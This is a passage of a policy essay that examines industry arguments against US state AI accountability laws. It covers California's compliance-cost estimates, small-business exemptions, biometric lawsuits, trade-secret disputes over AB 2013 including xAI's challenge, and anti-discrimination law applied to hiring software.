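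The California Privacy Protection Agency completed the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They require some businesses to carry out cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and they give consumers rights to learn about and opt out of automated decisions. Only the provisions on automated decisions resemble an algorithmic accountability bill.

The Chamber's number matches the California Privacy Protection Agency's own. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that a small business will pay $15,831 a year after the first year. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, gives $16,377. The agency's initial estimate was much higher. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which the agency commissioned, put the direct cost to business at $3.5 billion in the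 first year. The California Department of Finance (2024) restated that figure and gave an average of $1 billion a year over ten years.

| Agency's estimate | Rules as proposed | Rules as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses, ten years | $9.725 billion | $4.835 billion |
| Small business, initial cost | $7,045 to $92,896 | $6,058 to $36,950 |
| Small business, each later year | $19,317 | $15,831 |
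| Typical business, each later year | $26,015 | $19,750 |

One reason for the drop is that the agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions. The draft covered software that substantially helped a person decide. The adopted version covers only software that replaces the person, or whose output a business uses without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. The agency also removed insurance and criminal justice from its list of significant decisions and stated that advertising is not one. It then estimated that the automated-decision rules would apply to only 10% of the businesses under the privacy law, or 5,233 firms.

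Other changes had nothing to do with AI. The agency simplified the cybersecurity audits and expected them to take 25% fewer hours. It also lowered its estimate, without reducing what any firm would pay, by applying a 30% saving in audit hours to every firm. It had previously counted that saving only for firms already using a recognised security framework, but extended it because existing law already requires reasonable security.

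Most of the remaining cost isn't about AI either. Cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the ten-year total, and the automated-decision rules make up 9%, or $448 million. Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of California's "10-page rule on algorithms" at over half a billion dollars, which is more than the agency's final figure. Still, $448 million over ten years is about $8,600 a year for each of the 5,233 firms, a serious expense for a small firm.

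The agency's figures support the fixed-cost argument. A small business would pay about 80% as much each year as a typical business, although it has far fewer workers and much less revenue. CalChamber thought the estimates were too low. *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, by its consultants Genest and Williams (2024), predicted a substantial net loss to the state. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reported the consultants' finding that the agency had understated the pay of outside auditors and employees. If the consultants were right, the cost to a covered small firm could exceed $16,000.

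Nobody can check this claim yet because firms have incurred few of the costs so far. They have until January 2027 to comply with the automated-decision rules, and those with under $50 million in revenue have until April 2030 to finish their first cybersecurity audit. The agency's estimate of $282 billion in benefits is also untested. It comes entirely from predicted reductions in cybercrime and includes nothing for fairer automated decisions.

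Crenshaw and Richards also made larger forecasts, based on Colorado's 2024 act. Using a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, they estimated that similar rules nationwide would slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% and could eliminate 92,000 jobs. They raised the possible loss to 713,000 jobs by also assuming that productivity would fall by 1%, and the size of this second forecast depends almost entirely on that assumption. Since Colorado repealed the act, no one can compare either number with results there.

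### Whether the rules reach a coffee shop

California's privacy law applies only to businesses that have more than a set amount of annual revenue, that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. According to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024), the revenue limit rose from $25 million to $26.625 million in January 2025.

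A shop that takes $7 per sale would need more than 10,000 sales a day to reach the revenue threshold, and it would not earn half its income from selling data. The 100,000-person test is the only one it might meet, because "sharing" includes passing data to advertising companies for targeted adverts. A café with advertising trackers on its website would need about 274 new California visitors a day to reach 100,000 in a year. A chain with a popular app could reach that number, but a single local shop almost certainly couldn't.

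Even a café that met the test would avoid the most expensive duty, the cybersecurity audit. According to DLA Piper (2025), the audits apply to businesses that earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data, or that have at least $25 million in revenue and handle large volumes of data. The automated-decision rules would apply only if the café let software make significant decisions by itself, for example by rejecting job applicants with no human review.

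Of the 52,326 businesses that the agency expected the rules to affect, between 6,915 and 27,659 were small. Behnke and colleagues explain that the upper figure is based on the assumption that every small firm in certain data-heavy industries handles data on 100,000 people. California has roughly four million small businesses, so even the upper figure is less than 1% of them. The $16,000 figure therefore does not hold for small businesses in general, though it is a reasonable forecast, not yet testable, for those the rules cover.

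The Chamber has a better argument about indirect costs. Behnke and colleagues expected compliance costs to spread from covered firms through their supply chains. A café that buys scheduling or payroll software from a covered company may pay more for it, but the increase would be much smaller than $16,000 because the vendor would divide its costs among many customers.

Fear of the rules can also change behaviour. Crenshaw and Richards reported that 65% of small businesses worried about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. A survey like this can't show how many of the respondents would have any duties under these laws. A café owner who owes nothing but believes she owes $16,000 a year may well drop her software.

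### What the size exemptions do

Legislators often answer the fixed-cost argument by exempting small firms, and the details determine how much of the argument remains.

| Measure | Size rule | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2930, earlier text | No impact assessment for deployers with fewer than 25 employees, unless their tools affect more than 999 people | Weakens it for very small firms that decide about few people |
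| AB 2930, late text | Same rule, with the limit raised to 55 employees | Weakens it further, but leaves the cost of notices |
| AB 1018, May 2025 text | None for deployers; opponents asked to exempt firms with 100 employees or fewer | Leaves it at nearly full strength |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | No impact assessment or risk programme for deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees, if they use the tool as intended and do not train it on their own data | Would have weakened it, but never took effect |
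| California SB 53 | Heaviest duties only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Removes most of it |

The 25-employee limit comes from the California State Assembly committee's analysis of AB 2930. The exemption also has a limit of 999 people affected, which matters a great deal in hiring. A firm with ten workers that advertises four jobs online and gets 250 applications for each loses the exemption if software screens all 1,000 applicants. Critics could fairly say that the exemption would not protect many of the firms it was written for. But the second limit has a purpose, since a tiny company that screens tenants for hundreds of landlords can do more harm than a factory with 500 workers.

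CalChamber's proposed exemption from AB 1018 would have gone much further. Firms with fewer than 100 employees make up about 98% of American firms with employees and employ about a third of private-sector workers. The exemption would have excluded nearly every employer in California and left a large minority of workers without the bill's protections. The App Association, which represents small software companies, argues that most small-business AI poses minimal risk. If so, exempting low-risk uses would protect those firms without also exempting small firms that sell risky software.

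AB 1018 limited its most expensive duty, using an outside auditor, to deployers whose decisions affected more than 5,999 people in three years, or about 2,000 a year. CalChamber wrote that this threshold was so low it would "invariably capture all tools". That overstates its reach, because a firm that fills a few jobs a year would rarely get 2,000 applicants.

Exemptions can discourage firms from growing past the threshold. A firm that hires its 55th employee would face every duty it had avoided, so it has a reason to stop at 54. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found this effect in France, where many labour regulations begin at 50 employees and an unusual number of firms have 49.

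Colorado's exemption was never tested in practice, because the governor signed the repeal only weeks before the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A lawsuit by xAI could also delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The small-firm claim is a weak argument against SB 53, because few start-ups could afford to train a model large enough for the law to cover.

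### What a bias audit costs

There is no public record of what audits under New York City's Local Law 144 cost, because employers don't have to include the price in the summaries they publish. Auditors quote privately, and the price depends on how many tools an employer uses and how well it has kept its data.

If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that made 20 hires a year would pay $1,000 per hire, while one that made 2,000 would pay $10. The city reduced this burden by letting several employers rely on one audit of the same tool, using their pooled data, though an employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data. Some vendors pay for the audit and let customers publish it, so a small employer with a common tool may pay little.

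CalChamber told the California Senate in 2025 that very few companies, and potentially only one, could do the audits that AB 1018 required, and that a legal mandate would let them charge inflated fees. The claim about a single auditor was probably wrong, because at least three firms, BABL AI, DCI Consulting and Holistic AI, were already selling bias audits for New York's law. The prediction of inflated fees can't be tested yet. Investigators found only 18 published audits among 391 employers in New York, so that market doesn't show what would happen to prices under heavy demand, and AB 1018's audits would have covered accuracy as well as bias.

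### Small firms after the GDPR

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies by how much they sold to European consumers. It found that the GDPR reduced the profits of exposed companies by 8% on average and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large technology companies lost very little, which closely matches the fixed-cost argument.

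Some of the damage to small firms came from customers dropping them. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. Shortly after the GDPR took effect, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. By the end of 2018, vendor use had returned to its earlier level.

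*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among more than 110,000 websites. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

Websites had a reason to prefer Google, because the GDPR can make a website responsible for what its vendors do with data, and a famous company looks like a safer partner than an unknown one. The same could happen under AI laws that hold deployers responsible for the tools they buy. An employer worried about liability would choose a large hiring-software company with a legal department, even if a start-up's product were fairer. Clear duties on developers might reduce this effect, since the employer could then rely on the developer's assessment.

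The GDPR also shows how an exemption for small firms can fail. It excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their data processing, but only if the processing is occasional. Almost every employer runs a regular payroll, so few small firms benefit.

This evidence partly supports the claim that broad data rules favour large firms. Firms did lose profits, but the change in the vendor market was at least partly temporary.

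### Lawsuits under the Illinois biometric law

In January 2025 the US Chamber opposed New Mexico's HB 60, a bill on high-risk AI that included a private right of action. Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, said such provisions have "a long track record of abuse, particularly against small businesses". The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which led companies to withhold some products from the state, is the best test of this warning.

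Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a business to get written consent before it collects a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face, and to publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. Damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation apply to firms of any size. The act produced few cases for several years. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, and lawyers had filed well over 1,000 cases by 2023. Many involved employers whose workers clocked in with a fingerprint.

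The largest payments came from large companies. Facebook settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million and TikTok for $92 million. The first case to reach a jury, in 2022, ended in a $228 million award against the railway company BNSF, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 truck drivers. The judge later set the damages aside, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

But lawyers also sued small businesses. L.A. Tan, a chain of tanning salons that scanned customers' fingerprints, agreed to one of the earliest settlements, for $1.5 million in 2016. A customer also sued Krishna Schaumburg Tan, which owned an L.A. Tan franchise. The company's insurer refused to defend it, and the dispute lasted until 2021, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the policy covered the claim. Insurers then began excluding biometric claims from their policies, so later defendants may have had less protection.

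The risk grew sharply in February 2023, when the court ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that each scan was a separate violation. If 30 workers each scanned their fingers four times a day for 250 days, their employer would commit 30,000 violations and face damages of $30 million at the lower rate. The court added that judges could award less, but a small firm could hardly risk a trial in the hope of a smaller award. White Castle estimated that its own liability could exceed $17 billion. It later settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker.

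Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act in August 2024. A person can now recover only once for repeated scans by the same method, so a firm with 30 workers faces $30,000 for negligence or $150,000 for recklessness. That is still a heavy loss, but many firms could survive it. Federal judges in Illinois disagreed that November about whether the new limit applied to cases already filed.

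Only the attorney general can sue under Texas's biometric law, and the first case was against Meta, which agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. An attorney general with limited staff has reason to pursue a company that affects millions of people. Where private suits are allowed, lawyers working for a share of the damages also sue small firms, because it is easy to prove that a firm used a fingerprint clock without a consent form.

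The Chamber's warning about small firms therefore proved accurate for laws that combine private lawsuits, fixed damages for each person and no exemption for small firms, but it does not apply to most of the AI bills. CalChamber's letter on AB 1018 welcomed the absence of a private right of action, although it objected that city attorneys, district attorneys and state agencies could all sue. A late version of AB 2930 let only the state's Civil Rights Department sue and limited financial penalties to cases of discrimination. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026), the attorney general will enforce Colorado's new law. Of the bills opponents attacked on this ground, New Mexico's HB 60 and Washington's HB 2157 come closest to the Illinois model.

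### Predicted and actual costs of earlier rules

Since no one can yet measure the cost of most AI duties, the accuracy of older regulatory cost forecasts is relevant evidence. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predictions with later findings for 28 rules, mostly US environmental and workplace-safety regulations. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

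Supporters of regulation often cite the study's finding that total costs were lower than predicted, but its other findings make this less reassuring. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, estimates of the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. Totals were lower largely because the rules achieved less than regulators had expected, sometimes because firms did not comply and sometimes because there was less of a problem to fix. New York's hiring law could have a low total cost for a similar reason if few employers buy audits, but those that do will pay the full price.

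Other reviews differ on how large the errors are. *Polluted Data* (Goodstein and Hodges, 1997) examined about a dozen rules and found that early estimates were nearly always too high, usually by a factor of two or more. The White House Office of Management and Budget reviewed 47 rules in 2005 and found that agencies had overestimated costs only somewhat more often than they had underestimated them. All these reviews cover only rules that someone chose to study again, and those rules may not be typical.

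Industry forecasts have sometimes been further off. Before Congress created a market in sulphur dioxide permits in 1990, industry estimated that cutting emissions would cost as much as $1,500 a ton. For much of the 1990s, a permit to emit a ton sold for less than $200. Power companies had found cheaper ways to cut emissions, including burning low-sulphur coal.

Cost estimates for audit rules have a worse record. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that assessing financial controls under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would cost the average public company $91,000 a year, excluding the outside auditor's fee. A survey of 217 mostly large companies by Financial Executives International later found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million, including that fee. The two figures cover different companies and expenses, but those differences can't explain the whole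 gap.

Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, small companies paid the most relative to their size. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, against 13 cents for those worth more than $1 billion. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the outside audit of their controls. Impact assessments and bias audits consist mainly of skilled labour and paperwork, so they resemble section 404 more than an emissions limit.

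## The claim that disclosure will expose trade secrets

Opponents object to what assessments and summaries reveal, as well as to the cost of preparing them. Under California and federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A trade secret can consist entirely of public material. Anyone can download Wikipedia, court opinions and a billion web pages, but a developer that has run expensive experiments to learn which of them improve a model, and in what proportions, may own a trade secret in that selection. Publication permanently destroys a trade secret, so a company gains very little by winning its case after it has published.

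Opponents say that published documents will show competitors how to copy a product, and that documents filed with the state will leak or reach people who want to sue.

### What the AB 2930 coalition wanted to keep private

Ronak Daylami's coalition letter on AB 2930, which CCIA published, concerns the second form. As introduced, the bill exempted trade secrets in impact assessments given to California's Civil Rights Department from the Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. The department had to redact them before releasing the rest. Daylami welcomed this protection but called it "far too narrow". She asked legislators to exempt the assessments "in their entirety" and to limit how far agencies could share them. Otherwise, she wrote, firms would be less candid and the assessments could become "fodder for litigation".

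That request covers much more than trade secrets. Suppose an assessment finds that a screening tool passes 30% of male applicants and 18% of female applicants. The department could black out the vendor's formula and still release the two percentages, which would help a rejected woman sue for discrimination.

The worry about candour is reasonable, because a firm that expects a plaintiff to read its assessment has a reason to test less and have its lawyers write up the results. California accepts similar reasoning in medicine and keeps the records of hospital committees that review doctors' work out of most lawsuits. But a patient who sues can still use her own medical records, while a rejected applicant often has no evidence besides the assessment of how the software treated people like her. Colorado's 2024 act took a middle course by letting the attorney general demand an assessment but not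 letting the public obtain it under the open records law. A firm that handed one over did not give up any legal privilege.

State agencies do leak confidential information. In June 2022, California's Department of Justice accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for concealed-carry permits. But drug makers have filed their manufacturing methods with the Food and Drug Administration for decades, so regularly filing valuable secrets with a government agency is at least workable.

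### The secrecy that already exists

Supporters of bills on government systems reply that secrecy already keeps the public from learning how the tools work. Idaho at first refused to explain its tool for allotting Medicaid home care, calling the formula a trade secret, and the errors in its data came out only through a lawsuit. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS, which kept the formulas secret, so teachers could not check their scores. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that the teachers' procedural due process claim could go to trial, and the district settled.

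For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public records requests about six predictive programs to agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail on how it was developed. Some agencies cited confidentiality agreements with vendors, but many had few records to give, so banning secrecy clauses would have solved only part of the problem.

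Most bills also let firms withhold real trade secrets. AB 2930 and SB 53 both allowed redaction, and under Colorado's act developers did not have to disclose trade secrets. Opponents of a bill with such a clause have to explain why the clause would fail. AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no such clause and requires firms to publish their disclosures, so it is the best available test of the fear that competitors will learn firms' secrets this way.

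### How AB 2013 lost its detail

Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic assemblymember and former engineer, introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. Her interest began when she heard doctors discuss AI for dispensing medication, according to KQED's *The Legislature’s Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry* (2024). Nobody could tell which patients such a system had learned from, and she compared the problem to a drug trial that had enrolled only white suburban men.

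Daylami, testifying for CalChamber, told an Assembly committee that the selection of data for a particular model "is itself proprietary". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered that the disclosures were like a list of ingredients. A food label doesn't give the recipe, so her comparison suggests that the risk to trade secrets begins when a bill also requires the equivalent of amounts and preparation steps.

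The April 2024 text came fairly close. It required a description of each dataset, including its source, its size, sample values and any cleaning. In *Artificial intelligence* (2024), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements modest overall, but accepted that a competitor might combine the descriptions and infer exactly what data a developer had used. They therefore proposed replacing the separate descriptions with a single "high-level summary" of the datasets.

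Later amendments removed more.

| Subject | Text before the April 2024 hearing | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Description of each dataset | High-level summary of the datasets |
| Size | Number of data points | General ranges allowed |
| Contents | Definition of each category, with sample values | Types of data points |
| Dates of use | First and last | First |
| Systems covered | AI in general | Generative AI |

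*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill's versions and the objections to each, and attributes much of this to lobbying. The staff analysis broadly supports this account, although staff saw no need for the express ban on private lawsuits that the coalition wanted. Industry groups also failed to limit the bill to high-risk systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) records that request alongside the California Labor Federation's argument that workers should know what data had shaped software that might be used to judge them.

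In late August, after the bill had passed, BSA (2024) still warned that it could force companies to reveal trade secrets and might discourage them from training on a broader set of data. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 2013*, 2024).

The opponents had won vaguer duties instead of a right to withhold secrets. Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the act doesn't define "high-level" and has no provision on trade secrets. The act also doesn't override existing trade secret protection under California law, according to Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024). A developer therefore has to guess how much detail is enough, and has no clause in the act to cite when it leaves something out.

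Within months, opponents of AB 2013 were defending it. In a March 2025 letter against AB 412, CalChamber (2025) praised the "careful balance" struck by the recent legislation on training data. AB 412, which lawmakers were still considering in June 2026, would make developers identify the copyrighted works they had trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argued that much of that information does not exist. CalChamber had an obvious reason to praise a mild law while fighting a stricter one, but its letter is hard to reconcile with the view that AB 2013 as enacted exposes trade secrets.

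### What developers posted

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Shen and colleagues compared the documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted. OpenAI's is short and names broad sources: public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data.

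Competitors learn almost nothing from the OpenAI and Google documents. Everyone in the industry already knew that large models train on public web pages, licensed material and user data, so that information isn't a trade secret. The public also learns little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says that an illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on her drawings may find a source and a collection period to look into, but no searchable list of works. Irwin's doctors would not learn which patients' data a system had trained on.

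Copyright liability also gives developers a reason to disclose little. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so a company that fails to disclose probably faces up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally break the disclosure rule rather than supply evidence for a copyright suit. Fear of exposing trade secrets and fear of copyright suits both lead companies to publish vague summaries, so readers can't tell from a summary which fear produced it.

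### xAI's takings claim

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a limited summary that, it said, gave away no secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

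In its motion, xAI argued first that AB 2013 violated the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. The company had to show that the law would make it publish trade secrets it owned, and that this would count as a taking.

The argument has some precedent. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, which the state could then publish. But the judges weighed the companies' losses against the public benefit, a step courts can skip only for a "per se" taking, in which the government in effect seizes the property. A commentator at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) knew of no company that had ever won a per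 se claim over trade secrets.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that its own datasets were trade secrets. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the industry. It argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, without alleging that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

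Courts let companies file sensitive evidence under seal, so a company can describe a secret in court without losing it, and xAI's failure to be specific counts against it. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) also objects that xAI claims data it obtained from others as its own secret. This criticism is weaker because the law protects compilations. A customer list, for example, can be a trade secret even though every customer knows their own name.

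The dispute depends on how much detail "high-level" requires. xAI asked whether a developer could name "the Internet" as a source or would have to list places such as the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. If "the Internet" is enough, the law threatens no secret, but if it isn't, several of the summaries already online probably fall short. The state has not settled the question, and LawAI noted that the attorney general had issued no guidance and had not begun to enforce the law. The state would not rule out enforcing it against xAI, which helped persuade Bernal that the company had a right to sue.

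### xAI's free-speech claim and the appeal

xAI's second argument was that the First Amendment limits the state's power to make a company speak. This claim does not depend on the value of the information. xAI could win it even if the summaries were useless to competitors, so a victory would not prove that disclosure exposes secrets.

The outcome depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and most laws fail. Courts apply an intermediate test to rules on commercial speech, which includes information that helps people decide what to buy. The state must then show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

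Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people compare AI products. xAI had argued that no consumer could learn anything useful from facts about training data, and he wrote that this strained credulity. He was less sure whether the law demanded more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. He also rejected xAI's claim that the law was too vague, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not find the law constitutional.

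xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and in May told it that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta's reply in July called the disclosures "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, with 28 scholars and groups, made the same argument in a supporting brief, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University also sided with the state, which is notable because such groups often oppose laws that compel speech. It argued that courts should go easier on laws that promote accurate information about products.

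In its September reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it does. The law remains in force. A ruling for xAI would only temporarily block the state from enforcing the law against the company, though the judges' reasoning would influence what other states try.

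### Redaction under SB 53

SB 53 requires more sensitive information than AB 2013 and protects it much more clearly. A developer may redact its published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 exempts safety incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services from the Public Records Act, along with summaries of risks from models that developers use internally. The office may share reports with other officials, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets.

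Developers can also protect information by leaving it out of the document. The safety policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, defined their danger thresholds mainly in words. OpenAI's "high" level for biology, for example, was a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. None of the three policies included the test questions or the scores that would show whether a model had reached its threshold. Developers have good reasons unrelated to competition for leaving these out. Publishing the questions could help someone build a weapon, and the tests would not accurately measure the abilities of a model that had seen the questions in training.

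xAI was more specific in its August 2025 framework. It set a limit of fewer than one in 20 on the share of restricted queries that its model could answer. The company that has fought hardest to keep its data sources secret was therefore willing to publish a numerical safety target. SB 53's duty to justify redactions does not help readers notice a number that a developer never wrote down, so its published documents can look complete even when they leave out a great deal.

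### Whether a disclosure has cost anyone a secret

No company has publicly identified a trade secret that it lost through a state AI disclosure. A company might not know that a competitor had learned something from its summary, or might not want to draw attention to it. But xAI has been quick to sue over secrets, and its other trade secret cases concern engineers who left. It sued a former engineer in August 2025, and it accused OpenAI of hiring away its engineers to get its secrets. A judge dismissed the OpenAI case and xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a rival can often hire the person who chose the datasets.

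The opponents' best evidence comes from Meta, which disclosed voluntarily. In February 2023 its paper on LLaMA, the company's first widely used language model, listed seven data sources and the share of training that came from each. In April the start-up Together and its partners released RedPajama, an open dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) built by following Meta's list. In July a group of authors sued Meta, citing the LLaMA paper as evidence that the company had trained on pirated books. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published later that month, had no such list.

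Meta's experience matches both of the opponents' fears, and the April 2024 text of AB 2013 would have required something similar. A rival who knew the source and size of every dataset could have estimated how much each contributed. The forecast is therefore credible for the original text, but it can't yet be tested because no state has required that much detail. Under the law that California enacted, the claim has not been borne out after eleven months. This doesn't show that the original fear was wrong, because the posted summaries are too vague to reveal a secret. The fear will be properly tested if the attorney general or a court decides that "high-level" means naming individual datasets.

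The forecast that giving documents to the state will expose trade secrets can't be tested yet either. AB 2930 died and Colorado repealed its act before officials received any impact assessments under either one, and SB 53's confidential reports are less than a year old. The number of filings will grow from April 2028, when businesses covered by California's privacy rules must start sending the state privacy agency information about their risk assessments. The agency will also be able to demand the full assessments.

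## The claim that existing law already covers the harm

Many opponents of algorithmic accountability bills argue that the harm is already illegal. In its June 2025 letter against AB 1018, CalChamber wrote that existing law forbids discrimination by software because it is "rights-based and not technology-specific". A landlord who turns away Black tenants breaks the law whether he relies on instinct, a spreadsheet or a trained model. CalChamber saw no need to change the statutes for each new technology, and warned that the bill's definitions would create confusion about what counts as discrimination. In 2024, when AB 2930 was before the legislature, CalChamber had offered to sponsor a bill declaring that algorithmic discrimination is discrimination under existing law.

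Supporters mostly accept that the old statutes apply but complain that people can't use them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1018 quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, as saying that the part software plays in a decision "is hidden from consumers". Opponents claim both that existing law applies to software and that it is enough, and the evidence for the first claim is much better.

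### Intent and effect

The main federal statutes on job discrimination are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, colour, religion, sex and national origin), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (people aged 40 and over) and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The age statute applies to employers with at least 20 workers, and the other two to employers with at least 15. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) covers employers with as few as five.

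Courts recognise two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and the plaintiff has to prove intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule has an unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company required diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

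Disparate impact matters most for software, because a model can disadvantage a group even if no one designed it to. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and by 2015 the company had found that the tool rated women lower for technical jobs. A woman rejected by such a tool would struggle to prove that the company intended to discriminate.

### Old statutes applied to software

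The simplest case did not involve machine learning. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, sued iTutorGroup, which hired American tutors to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified people as a result. One applicant discovered this by applying twice with the same details except for a later birth date the second time, and getting an interview only then. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but settled in August 2023 for $365,000. The case is weak evidence that existing law covers models whose bias nobody deliberately programmed, because it concerned an intentional age limit and a settlement sets no precedent.

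*Mobley v. Workday* is the harder test of the claim that existing law already covers the harm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argued that anti-discrimination statutes did not cover it because a software vendor is not an employer.

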